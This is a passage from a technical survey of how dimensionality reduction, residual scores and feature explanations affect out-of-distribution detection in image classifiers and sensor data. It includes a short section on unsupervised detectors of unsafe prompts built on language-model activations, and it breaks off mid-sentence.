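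The kNN results of Lakkapragada and colleagues do not support, as a general claim, their statement that reducing the dimension makes distances more meaningful. Dropping three-quarters of the features hardly changed kNN detection on the three smaller datasets, which is useful for reducing computation, but dropping half of them on ImageNet-1K made detection clearly worse. Lakkapragada and colleagues suspect that the dimensions discarded on ImageNet-1K were critical.

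For relative Mahalanobis on ImageNet-1K, keeping 2,048 components discards nothing, because the network has only 2,048 features. It just rotates the data, which leaves every distance unchanged. Far-OOD AUROC still rose by 0.7 points, presumably because of numerical differences between the two computations. Other changes of that size in the table may therefore have nothing to do with dimension.

### The residual as a score

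The methods above measure distance within the directions that PCA keeps. A detector can also measure how much of an input lies outside them. This part is the residual, and its length is the reconstruction error:

e(z) = ‖(z − μ) − U_q U_qᵀ(z − μ)‖

where the columns of U_q are the first q principal directions. If the training data lie close to a flat surface and an OOD input lies off it, the OOD input has a larger residual.

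In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that PCA-based detection works badly on raw network features. They improved it by scaling each feature vector to length one, as Sun and colleagues had done for kNN distance, and then mapping the scaled vectors into another space before applying PCA. The results are averages over four OOD sets, with the ordinary ImageNet-1K encoder.

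| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 57.5 | 84.4 |
| PCA residual after scaling to length one | 83.9 | 58.4 |
| Kernel PCA residual after scaling to length one | 87.5 | 48.6 |
| Kernel PCA residual without scaling | 50.6 | 94.9 |
| kNN distance after scaling to length one | 85.0 | 54.0 |

Scaling accounts for 26 of the 30 points gained, and it doesn't remove any dimensions. Suppose an ID vector has length 10, with a tenth of its length outside the kept directions, and an OOD vector has length 4, with a fifth outside. Their residuals are 1 and 0.8, so the OOD input looks more familiar. After scaling, the residuals are 0.1 and 0.2, so the OOD input correctly looks less familiar. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to the ID mean μ, which PCA subtracts from every input. When OOD vectors have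 different lengths, their own mean lies far from μ. Scaling brings the two means closer together.

The kernel step is for data that lie on a curved surface. If the training vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane, PCA needs both directions to describe them, so a new input at the centre has a residual of zero. Kernel PCA first maps the vectors to a space where their inner products equal the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). With γ = 1 and eight components, the residual is about 0.06 for points on the circle and about 0.76 for the centre.

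The exact mapping has infinitely many dimensions, and the usual way around it requires a table of kernel values for every pair of training images. Fang and colleagues approximate the mapping with random Fourier features. Each is a cosine,

φᵢ(z) = √(2/M) cos(ωᵢ·z + uᵢ)

where the vector ωᵢ comes from a normal distribution and the offset uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 2π. The inner product of two such lists is close to the Gaussian kernel. For ImageNet-1K, they used M = 4,096 of these features, twice the 2,048 that the encoder produces. The best-scoring version of this "reduction" therefore begins by doubling the dimension.

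Kernel PCA still needs far less time and storage than exact kNN search. Fang and colleagues measured 0.09 ms per image and 29 MiB of storage for kernel PCA, compared with 15.6 ms and 20 GiB for kNN. The 29 MiB cover only the projection matrix and the mean. The random vectors ωᵢ add 8.4 million numbers, or 34 MB at four bytes each, unless the program regenerates them from a stored seed. In the 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues replace the random cosines with comparisons to a small set of training images. They favour images near the boundary of the ID data, using the classifier's energy scores to find them, and report better detection with less computation.

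Kernel PCA also did better than kNN distance with the contrastive encoder (FPR95 of 32.1% against 38.5%) and on CIFAR-10 (27.3% against 30.8%). But the user has to choose γ, M and q, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the kernels by hand and tuned the parameters carefully. This weakens the claim that such detectors have few settings.

The residual is most useful when combined with the network's outputs. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing the energy score, has an average FPR95 of 31.4% on the same ImageNet test. Multiplying its score by a factor based on the kernel PCA residual lowers this to 17.7%. Xiaoyuan Guan and colleagues had already proposed a similar combination in 2023, using the plain PCA residual divided by the length of the vector. It reaches 18.7%, so the kernel improves the combined result by only one percentage point.

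### Random projection

PCA has to be fitted to data. Random projection only multiplies each feature vector by a matrix of random numbers with q rows and m columns. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that such a map can nearly preserve all the distances within a set of points. In a common form of their result, a map exists that changes every squared distance between N points by at most a share ε, provided that

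q ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The formula does not depend on the original dimension m. For N = 50,000 and ε = 0.2, the numerator is 43.3 and the denominator 0.0173, so the bound is about 2,500 dimensions, which is more than an encoder with 2,048 features has. The bound is more useful for very long vectors. For the 337 liver scans, it is about 1,340 dimensions instead of 98,304, but that is still too many for a covariance matrix estimated from 337 scans.

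The bound guarantees a maximum error for every pair at once, but typical errors are smaller, so engineers often use fewer dimensions. After a projection to q dimensions, the random error in a squared distance has a standard deviation of about √(2/q) times that squared distance, which is 2.8% for q = 2,500 and 10% for q = 200.

A projection that preserves distances also preserves their concentration. If the farthest training example is 5% farther from an input than the nearest one, it will still be about 5% farther after an accurate projection. A rough projection may make the distances more varied, but the added variation is random error that doesn't help identify unusual inputs.

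The errors can be larger than the difference the detector has to measure. In the earlier example with 10,000 independent normal features, shifting every feature by a quarter of a standard deviation raised the squared distance from the mean by about 6%, and the distance had an AUROC of 99.9%. A random projection to 2,500 dimensions lowers this to about 94%. When N is 50,000, the formula requires about 98,000 dimensions, almost ten times the original number, to guarantee that errors stay below 3% and so cannot close the 6% gap. Random projection therefore saves time and memory, as when Roth and colleagues used it to speed up the selection of stored patches, but nothing in the theory suggests that it should improve detection.

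### Autoencoders

The short code inside an autoencoder is a learned reduction that can follow curved surfaces. Scoring by reconstruction error alone can miss inputs that are far from the training data. Suppose the training data lie on a line between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the autoencoder has learned to store the position along the line. An input at (10, 10) is far from all the training data and has an unusual code, but it lies on the same line, so the autoencoder may reconstruct it with no error.

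In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), Taylor Denouden and colleagues therefore add the two quantities:

score = α · (Mahalanobis distance of the code) + β · (reconstruction error)

The weights α and β are each one divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding quantity on held-out ID images, so neither quantity dominates the other. The method needs no class labels. They tested it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each digit, they trained ten autoencoders with codes of different lengths on images of that digit alone, and treated the other nine digits as OOD.

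| FPR95 (%), reconstruction error alone / combined score | Code of 2 | Code of 8 | Code of 32 | Code of 128 | Code of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on digit 0 | 24.0 / 7.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 19.6 / 2.0 | 76.4 / 9.5 | 96.7 / 84.2 |
| Trained on digit 5 | 27.2 / 65.6 | 98.2 / 38.3 | 99.8 / 20.2 | 100 / 45.7 | 100 / 86.1 |
| Trained on digit 6 | 52.4 / 28.8 | 38.0 / 28.0 | 83.6 / 5.8 | 91.6 / 11.5 | 97.0 / 74.7 |

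A smaller dimension helps here, up to a point. With a long code, the autoencoder can rebuild almost any image, including digits it has never seen, so the reconstruction error no longer separates those digits from the one it was trained on. With a very short code, it rebuilds even the digit it was trained on badly. Combining the reconstruction error with the distance makes the code length less critical, because the distance catches unseen digits that the autoencoder rebuilds well from unusual codes. For digit 6, the combined score stays below 15% for every length tested from 16 to 128, while the reconstruction error alone never gets below 38%.

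The combined score is not always better. It did worse for digit 5 with a code of two numbers, and slightly worse for digit 1, which the reconstruction error already separated almost perfectly. MNIST is a very easy dataset, and Denouden and colleagues leave natural photographs to later work. It is hard to predict how well the best code lengths would carry over to photographs, where an autoencoder has much more to reconstruct.

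The deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model (DAGMM), which Bo Zong and colleagues published in 2018, also combines the code with measures of reconstruction error. It estimates the probability density of the combined vector as a weighted sum of several normal distributions, and a low density gives a high score. DAGMM trains the autoencoder and the density model together so that the code suits the density estimate. A penalty on very small variances keeps the covariance matrices invertible, which avoids the fault that ruined the unreduced liver scores. Han and colleagues attributed DAGMM's poor results in *ADBench* to its many settings.

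### Training with a subset of features

Ghosal and colleagues change the encoder instead of its output. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, trains a classifier to base each decision on only some of its features. An ordinary classifier computes a class's logit by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. Subspace Nearest Neighbor adds only the s largest products. If the products for a class are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1 and s is 2, the logit is 5, whereas the ordinary sum is 4.5. The selected features can differ between classes and between images, so a "dog" decision might depend on the tail and a "bird" decision on the wings. Training is otherwise standard and uses class labels throughout.

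On CIFAR-100, with a network that has 342 features and s set to a quarter of them, the average FPR95 of the kNN distance over six OOD sets fell from 47.2% to 31.3%, and the AUROC rose from 85.3% to 90.8%. Training took slightly less time than usual, and accuracy on ID images did not fall. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, about the same as for the energy score.

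The detector still uses all 342 dimensions after this training. When a new image arrives, the method scales its whole feature vector to length one and computes the kNN distance to the stored training vectors, without masking any features. Ghosal and colleagues present the training as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality and connect it to Theorem 4.1, in which the error term grows with m. Training may lower the vectors' intrinsic dimension, which would make the theorem more relevant, but the gain in detection doesn't prove that it does.

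Their own comparison of ways to choose the features is more informative. They trained three networks that each used a quarter of the features for every decision.

| Features used in training | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary training) | 47.2 | 85.3 |
| A random quarter | 42.2 | 85.0 |
| The least relevant quarter | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| The most relevant quarter | 31.3 | 90.8 |

The last three networks use the same number of features, but their FPR95 values differ by up to 33 points. Training with a random quarter of the features lowers FPR95 by five points and barely changes AUROC, so using fewer features explains at most a third of the 16-point gain. The rest depends on which features the network learns to rely on, and the class labels determine that.

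The benefit also depends on the detector. Retraining reduced the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance by ten points, to 34.7%, with the CIFAR-10 network, but by only two points, to 55.1%, with the CIFAR-100 network. Retraining also adds more work to a safety case than PCA does. PCA leaves the classifier unchanged, so the existing test results still hold. A retrained classifier is a new component, so engineers have to verify its predictions again as well as its alarms.

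## Which directions a reduction has to keep

PCA keeps the directions in which ID data vary most. But an anomaly may appear in a direction where ID data hardly vary, and PCA then discards the information the detector needs. This happens in the earlier radar and camera example, where the two standardised features, an object's closeness and its height in the image, had a correlation of 0.9.

The principal directions of those data are the two diagonals. Along the wide diagonal, closeness and height rise together, and the variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Along the narrow diagonal, one rises as the other falls, and the variance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An object at (x₁, x₂) has the coordinates

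y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

and its squared Mahalanobis distance is y₁²/1.9 + y₂²/0.1. The close object that looks short, at (2, −2), has y₁ = 0 and y₂² = 8, so its entire score of 80 comes from the narrow direction. PCA with one component keeps the wide direction, which holds 95% of the variance, and the object's score falls to 0, the lowest possible. The ordinary object at (2, 2) still scores 4.2, so the detector now ranks the two in the wrong order.

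A detector that kept only the narrow direction would miss some other objects. A lorry just in front of the car might lie at (5, 5), far closer and taller than the pedestrians in the training data. Its full score is 26, above the threshold of 6, but all of it comes from the wide direction, so the narrow direction alone would give it a score of 0.

### Data invariants

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that without labels, the narrow directions define an OOD input. They call a property an invariant if it is the same throughout the training set. If every training image shows a white pentagon at one angle, a pentagon at another angle is OOD. If the training images instead show many shapes at one angle, a new shape at that angle is in-distribution. They reject the usual definition of OOD as low density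 because a photograph of a rare breed, such as the Norwegian Lundehund, would lie in a sparse region of a set of dog photographs but still show a dog.

Formally, an invariant is a function g of the feature vector that equals 0 for every training example but not for every possible input. Real data are noisy, so Doorenbos and colleagues look for functions whose average squared value e over the training set is as small as possible. Each function must have a gradient of length one, at right angles to the gradients of the others. The score adds up how badly an input violates them:

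s²(z) = Σ gₖ(z)² / eₖ

If the functions are linear apart from a constant, the solution is PCA in reverse order, starting with the narrowest direction. The score s² is then the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the radar and camera example, the tightest invariant is g = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is zero when the two sensors agree, with e = 0.1. The wide direction stays in the sum but has less weight, so nobody has to decide how many directions to drop.

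They tested the idea with MahaAD, a detector that Rippel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It takes features from several layers of an ImageNet classifier, computes a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage for each layer, and adds the distances. Fitting it to a new dataset requires no labels, although the encoder was trained with class labels. The benchmark had 73 tests in five groups, covering single object classes, factory defects, medical images and two kinds of change in image style. With a ResNet-101 encoder, MahaAD had a mean AUROC of 86.5% over the five groups. MSCL, which trains its encoder further on each dataset, had 84.1%, and kNN distance on pretrained features had 77.5%.

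These means exaggerate the differences, because one of the five groups contains a single test, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, on which kNN distance reached only 57.4%. If all 73 tests count equally, the three means are 86.8%, 86.1% and 84.1%. MahaAD's advantage in fitting time is clearer. It took about 90 seconds to fit to CIFAR-10, while SSD, a detector that trains its own encoder, took more than 12 hours.

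Doorenbos and colleagues provide more direct evidence from four tests in which they computed the distance from only some of the principal components. When they added the highest-variance components first, AUROC rose slowly and levelled off only after the included components held more than 80% of the variance, but when they added the lowest-variance components first, it levelled off at about 3%. They note that Rippel and colleagues had observed something similar while studying dimensionality reduction, as had Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) for supervised detectors. Network features often have a long tail of low-variance directions, however, so the last 3% of the variance could be spread over hundreds of directions, while a few dozen high-variance ones might hold 80%.

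The definition also excludes many near-OOD inputs. If the training set contains several classes, the class is not an invariant, so an image of a new class need not count as OOD. Doorenbos and colleagues therefore left CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 out of their benchmark. When they added more CIFAR-10 classes to the training set, MahaAD got worse at separating CIFAR-100 images but still detected house numbers and handwritten digits. So their evidence for narrow directions comes mostly from training sets with one theme, or from inputs that look plainly different.

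### Scoring what PCA leaves out

A detector can use the narrow directions without estimating a separate variance for each. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures the length of the residual left after projecting a feature vector onto the first D principal directions. It multiplies this length by a constant α, chosen so that the scaled length and the largest logit have the same average over the training data. The scaled length becomes the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and the score is the softmax probability of that class.

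Suppose that α is 5 and an image has the logits 10 and 4. A residual of 1.6 gives a virtual logit of 8 and a score of 0.12, while a residual of 2.6 gives 13 and a score of 0.95. ViM ranks images in the same order as

α · ‖residual‖ − ln Σ exp(lᵢ)

where the lᵢ are the ordinary logits. The second term is the energy score, so ViM adds the residual to an existing output score. The method uses class labels, through the classifier, but no OOD examples.

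Every direction in the residual has the same weight, so one badly estimated variance can't dominate the score as it can in a Mahalanobis distance. But the detector also ignores which discarded directions are the narrowest. The residual also contains no information about which class an image resembles. Wang and colleagues say this is why it does worse on iNaturalist, where detection depends on subtle differences between kinds of plant and animal. ViM, which adds the logits, had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets with one ImageNet network, against 86.6% for the best competing method.

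*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares ViM with the energy score on ImageNet, using three networks. ViM's far-OOD AUROC was higher by 14 points with ViT-B/16, 12 with Swin-T and 3 with ResNet-50. Its near-OOD AUROC was higher by 15 points with ViT-B/16 and 2 with Swin-T, but lower by 4 with ResNet-50. The residual is thus a more dependable sign of far-OOD inputs than of near-OOD ones.

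### How many directions to keep

ViM's inventors suggest choosing D by the length of the feature vector. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced the NINCO test set, follows their rule and keeps 1,000 directions for vectors with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with 768 to 2,047, and half as many directions as features for shorter ones. The rule is easy to apply but doesn't account for how the variance is distributed.

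*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses PCA to choose which directions to keep. It replaces the usual features with a gradient, a list of how strongly each weight in the network affects the energy score for a given input. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this list has about 11 million entries, and the gradients of the 50,000 training images can span only a tiny fraction of the directions. The method then computes the kNN distance in the reduced space. Neither PCA nor the distance needs class labels, though the classifier does.

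With ten components, the average FPR95 over four OOD sets was 36.1%, worse than the 27.6% of kNN distance on ordinary features. With 200 components, it fell to 21.6%. Wu and colleagues tried values from 10 to 250 and got the best result with 230, where the components hold almost all the variance of the training gradients. They therefore recommend the smallest number that covers the whole variance. On ImageNet, they used the average gradient of each class instead of PCA, so the reduction too needed labels. Detection there improved up to 1,000 dimensions, the most they tried.

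This result is consistent with the case for narrow directions. Even a reduction from 11 million dimensions to 200 keeps most of the directions in which ID gradients vary a little, if it keeps almost all the variance. Wu and colleagues found that ID and OOD gradients differed more clearly in the later components than in the early ones. The residual, which the reduction discards, also differed, making up 8% of the gradient's length for ID test images and 87% for house numbers.

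They consider the residual to take too much computation for gradients and do not use it in the score. But its squared length is the squared length of the whole gradient minus that of the projection, so it would take very little extra computation once the projection is known. Scoring one image took 0.69 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the gradient, and finding the 200 directions took 14 hours on four graphics cards.

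Wu and colleagues also argue that reduction moves ID and OOD inputs further apart. They report that an ID test gradient lies 1.32 from its nearest training gradient in the full space and 0.49 in the reduced one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 8% residual. If ID gradients lie almost entirely inside the subspace, projecting them should barely change the distances between them, so some other difference between the two calculations probably explains most of the drop.

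### Sixteen directions for each class

Shin and Kim found that a much smaller subspace can help with near-OOD inputs if each class has its own. They train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a feature vector as a sum of at most 32 directions from a learned collection of 6,144. For each ImageNet class, they pick the 16 directions that are most active on its training images. For a new image, they compute a squared Mahalanobis distance within the 16-dimensional subspace of the image's predicted class. They standardise this distance and add half the result to another detector's standardised score.

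The method uses class labels but no OOD examples. Its covariance matrices are easy to estimate, since each has only 136 distinct entries, estimated from up to 300 images.

The table compares different subspaces for computing the distance added to Mahalanobis++, which is the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one.

| Near-OOD AUROC (%) | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
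| Mahalanobis++ alone | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| Plus 16 most active directions, one covariance per class | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Plus 16 most active directions, shared covariance | 80.6 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| Plus 16 random directions, one covariance per class | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| Plus PCA directions of each class | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.4 |
| Plus all features, one covariance per class with shrinkage | 80.5 | 75.6 | 79.1 |

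Random directions do not help, so a low dimension is not enough. Using all the features helps less than using 16 good ones. The PCA row fits worst with the view that narrow directions matter most, because PCA picks the directions in which a class varies most, and these give the best result on two of the three networks. A near-OOD image may resemble its predicted class overall but have an unusual combination of that class's typical features.

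But Mahalanobis++ already covers every direction, including the narrow ones, so the experiment tests which directions deserve extra weight, not which ones a detector can discard. On their own, the 16-dimensional distances detect plain textures poorly, with an AUROC of about 74% to 78% on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Shin and Kim explain that a texture with no object in it deviates little within a class's subspace.

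Adding the distance improved the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. But the gains over strong detectors were small, and Mahalanobis++ with the added distance still had a near-OOD FPR95 of 64% to 67% on the three networks in the table. They looked for a subspace size below 16 that would do as well and found none, but this does not show that 16 is best.

They link the size needed to the participation ratio, a rough count of the directions that hold most of the variance:

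(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Networks with a low ratio lost the most when the subspaces shrank to two directions, but the ratio is a poor guide in general to how many directions a detector needs. For the radar and camera data it is 4/3.62, or about 1.1, which suggests keeping one direction. That would be the wrong direction for detecting the close object that looks short.

### Subspaces in language models

A detector can also find several subspaces without class labels. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fits detectors to the internal vectors of six language models, using about 206,000 safe texts for each model and no unsafe ones. A sparse autoencoder turns each vector into a much longer list of features, typically 16,384, of which about 100 are active. The simpler of the two detectors groups the safe texts into clusters, keeps the 1% to 2% of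 features that are active most often, and adds up a new text's differences from the nearest cluster centre in those features. The other learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores each text by its reconstruction error.

The detectors were tested on hateful language, requests for harmful content, and attacks that try to bypass a model's safeguards. The table gives averages over the five larger models.

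| Detector | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on the original vectors | 89.3 |
| Mixture of normal distributions on the original vectors | 90.3 |
| Cluster distance, same frequent features for all clusters | 90.4 |
| Cluster distance, frequent features of each cluster | 79.0 |
| Reconstruction error, learned features for each cluster | 90.9 |

A small share of the features separates safe from unsafe texts about as well as the full vectors do, but not clearly better. Mahalanobis distance, which uses every direction, comes within two points of the best result, probably because there are roughly 50 safe texts for each of the 4,096 or so entries in a vector, enough to estimate the covariance matrix well. Using only each cluster's own frequent features gave a low result, so a more local subspace can be worse. For the simpler detector, restricting the features raised AUROC by 12 and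 9 points on two of the models and by at most one point on the other three.

Chen and colleagues support the approach with a theorem that bounds how often two detectors, one fitted to a finite sample and the other to unlimited data, classify a safe text differently. The sampling error depends on how many of the selected features vary within a cluster. They point out that the theorem cannot establish whether those features separate safe texts from unsafe ones, since that depends on the unsafe texts.

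The detectors also flagged many harmless texts of an unfamiliar kind. Chen and colleagues set the threshold of the simpler detector to flag 5% of familiar safe texts, then tried it on everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help. It flagged between 12% and 92% of these texts, depending on the model. Adding them to the safe texts lowered AUROC to between 27% and 75%, with three models below chance.

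Many of these alarms are correct as OOD detection, because the texts were unlike the training data, but they are false alarms in a test for unsafe content. To reduce them, Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The false alarm rate on the remaining harmless texts fell to at most 4.1%. But this step uses OOD examples, and the remaining texts came from the same two collections as the labelled ones, so a third kind of harmless text could still cause many false alarms.

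### When narrow directions help

A shift of length s along a direction with variance λ adds s²/λ to the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the radar and camera data, a shift along the narrow direction therefore adds 19 times as much as a shift of the same length along the wide one. Narrow directions are most useful when an anomaly breaks a relation that holds in the ID data, as a faulty sensor might. If the anomaly instead exaggerates an ordinary variation, as the lorry does, the detector needs the wide directions.

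The small variances estimated for narrow directions also have to hold for new ID inputs. Suppose a fault adds 80 to the squared distance through one of 500 narrow directions. If the estimated variances are right, the sum of the 500 terms has a standard deviation of about 32 on ID inputs, so the fault raises the squared distance by 2.5 standard deviations. If new ID inputs have four times the estimated variance in all these directions, the standard deviation is about 126 and the fault is hard to detect. This is why dropping narrow directions could make the Mahalanobis distance work on the liver scans and on CIFAR-100, even though they can carry the signal.

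Engineers can check for this problem without OOD examples. For each direction j, they average yⱼ²/λⱼ over held-out ID inputs. The average should be about 1. If it is much higher, the training variance λⱼ is too small, and they can replace it with the held-out variance, apply shrinkage or drop the direction. They then need fresh ID inputs to set the threshold.

A single set of directions works best when all ID inputs share the same regularities. Stop signs are red and octagonal, but traffic signs come in several colours and shapes. A blue octagon therefore breaks a strict rule for stop signs but only a much looser one for traffic signs as a whole. A separate subspace for each class or cluster can capture the stricter rule, but each subspace has fewer training examples, and an input assigned to the wrong class or cluster is compared with the wrong rule.

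If OOD examples are available, a program can learn the directions that separate them from ID data. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) retrain a classifier with class labels and auxiliary outliers, while fitting one subspace to the ID features and another to the outliers. They scale each vector to length one, then score it by comparing its squared residuals from the two subspaces. Suppose the ID subspace is the wide diagonal of the radar and camera data, and the outliers are objects on which the sensors disagree, so their subspace is the narrow diagonal. If the score is the ID residual minus the outlier residual, the close object that looks short gets 1. The lorry gets −1, the same as the ordinary object at (2, 2), because the outliers included nothing like it.

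## Whether explanations survive reduction and learned features

If a detector flags a car because of its brake temperature, a mechanic knows where to look. If it flags a camera frame because of entry 317 in an encoder's output, nobody does, although the arithmetic can be just as simple. An assessor may want to know three things about an alarm:

- how the detector computed the score
- which properties of the input made the score high
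- whether those properties matter to safety

Suppose a kNN detector on encoder features flags a night frame. An assessor can recompute the score from the stored vectors, but the cause is harder to establish. The closest training images are all day frames, which suggests darkness, but they may also differ from the flagged frame in showing dry roads, and the assessor cannot tell from the distance which difference mattered. The assessor also cannot tell from the score whether the pedestrian detector works at night.

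Named features help engineers find the cause of an alarm, but not judge its importance. Hodge and colleagues list several possible causes of a shift in the inputs, including heavier fog than the designers expected, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. An alarm might correctly point to an outside temperature of 30, which means the road may be icy if the reading is in Fahrenheit, or that the day is warm and the software is faulty if it is in Celsius. Engineers need to know the system and its hazards to decide which it is and how the car should respond.

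### Dividing a Mahalanobis distance among features

*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) shows how to divide the score, a squared Mahalanobis distance, exactly among named features. It uses a rule from game theory that splits a group's winnings among its players. Every feature starts at its mean, where the distance is zero, and the features switch to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the amount its switch adds to the squared distance, averaged over all possible orders.

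In the earlier radar and camera example, the object that was close but looked short, at (2, −2), had a squared distance of 80. Switching closeness first adds 21, and switching height then adds 59. In the other order the two amounts swap, so each feature contributes 40. With many features there are far too many orders to try, but Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that the average has a simple formula:

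φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) · Σⱼ ωⱼₖ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

where ωⱼₖ is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix. The contributions add up to the squared distance and cost almost nothing extra, because they appear as intermediate results when a program computes the distance. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) uses the same decomposition in work on data whose observations are matrices.

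Another formula separates out the effect of pairs of readings. For the object at (2, −2), it attributes about 76 of the 80 to the combination of the two readings, much as the earlier rearrangement of the distance did.

However, the division depends on the value given to a feature that has not yet switched. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use the feature's mean, which keeps the calculation fast and requires no assumption about the distribution. They also mention using the value that the other features predict. An object at (3, 1), very close and slightly tall, has a squared distance of 24.2. With the mean, closeness contributes 33.2 and height −8.9, so the height seems to make the object more ordinary. With predicted values, closeness contributes 16.1 and height 8.1, so the height seems to make it stranger. A safety case that reports such contributions should therefore state which value was used.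 Mayrhofer and Filzmoser support their method with simulations and real datasets, but not with a test on people.

### What each reduction leaves

Selecting a few of the original features preserves the explanation best, since each keeps its name and units. An alarm's explanation can never include a feature the engineers left out, so they still have to justify the selection.

A principal component is a weighted sum of all the original features. With two features, it is easy to describe. In the radar and camera data, the wide direction means "closer and taller" and the narrow one means "the sensors disagree". With 100 readings, one component might combine brake temperature, engine speed and tyre pressure with positive and negative weights, and have no everyday name. If two components have nearly the same variance, a few new training examples can also rotate them, so their old names may no longer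 apply after refitting.

An assessor can still trace the score back to the original readings, because each PCA component is a weighted sum of them. The Shapley formula works if the assessor replaces the inverse covariance matrix with its counterpart for the kept directions, but the contributions then cover only those directions. If PCA keeps only the wide direction, the object at (2, −2) scores 0 and both contributions are 0. These contributions are correct for the reduced detector, but they do not show that the sensors disagree.

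With two features, engineers can see such a failure in a plot. *phepy* (Tyree, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) provides three small test problems for this purpose. The training points lie along a line, around a wavy circle, or in a cloud with ten features, one of them constant. The reconstruction error after PCA has an AUROC of 100% on the line, 50% on the circle and 59% on the cloud. A plot of the score for the circle shows where the detector goes wrong, but engineers can't draw such a plot for 2,048 features.

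Tyree and colleagues point out that distances between raw high-dimensional inputs are already hard to interpret, so using an encoder on images may not make a detector much harder to explain.

UMAP's output is harder to interpret than PCA's. UMAP's axes have no fixed meaning, since flipping the embedding upside down would keep the same neighbours together. No simple formula maps a coordinate back to the input, so the assessor can only look at neighbouring examples.

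A sparse autoencoder yields features that often respond to one recognisable pattern. A person or another model labels each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but the label can be wrong. A feature labelled "stop sign" might respond to anything red, and its strongest examples would not reveal this if they all happened to be stop signs. Engineers can check a label by asking people to use it to predict which new images will activate the feature, including images that activate it only weakly. The good detection results with sparse features in the previous section do not show that the labels are right, because a detector works equally well with wrong ones.

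### Neighbours with heatmaps

Two methods from 2025 try to explain alarms on encoder features more fully. In *STOOD-X Methodology*, Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025) combine neighbour images with heatmaps. Their detector takes the class that the network predicts and finds the 500 training images in it that are nearest to the new image. It then compares their distances to the new image with their distances to their own neighbours, using a Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the distances and assumes no particular distribution. The score is the test's p-value, and a low value indicates that the image is OOD.

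With the ViT-B/16 network on ImageNet, the method has an AUROC of 81.9% on near-OOD images and 92.2% on far-OOD images, compared with 74.1% and 90.8% for plain kNN distance. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC is about one point lower than that of kNN distance in both tests. The method needs class labels. Sevillano and colleagues also used the near-OOD results to choose the share of features to use, which slightly inflates those results.

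They describe the p-value as how likely the image is to belong to the original distribution, which a p-value does not measure. The test also assumes that the distances are independent, but all 500 of the new image's distances are measured from that same image. With 500 distances in each group, the p-value falls below 5% once the new image's distances are larger in about 53% of comparisons. Many ordinary images could lie slightly further out than their neighbours and so get a p-value below 5%. An assessor can recompute the score but would be wrong to read 2% as a 2% chance that the image is familiar. Engineers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on held-out in-distribution images.

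The program explains its result by showing the new image beside its nearest neighbours and marking where each of the three most prominent features appears. Sevillano and colleagues give two examples. The first is an ordinary test image of a tench, a freshwater fish, with a score of 52%. One feature marks the fish, another the head of the man holding it, and the third the background. The network has evidently learned to associate tench with anglers. The second example is an OOD image that the network classifies as a fox, with a score of 2%. The features for a fox's face and back both mark a stone in the middle of the picture, and the third marks stones in the background, which also appear in the neighbours.

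These pictures come closer to identifying a cause than neighbours alone. But the best version for ViT-B/16 computes distances from about a quarter of the network's 768 features, and the user sees only three. The most prominent features may not be the ones that made the distances large, since an image can also be far from its neighbours because it lacks something they have. Using fewer features would narrow the gap between what the detector uses and what the user sees. Using an eighth of them works about as well as using all of them on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers near-OOD AUROC by 1.6 points and far-OOD AUROC by 2.7 points. Sevillano and colleagues write that the explanations help users find biases, but they report no test with users.

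### Counterfactual distance

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that makes the classifier choose another class. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use the size of the change as a score, on the view that OOD inputs tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes. For an input with encoder features z and C known classes, the score is

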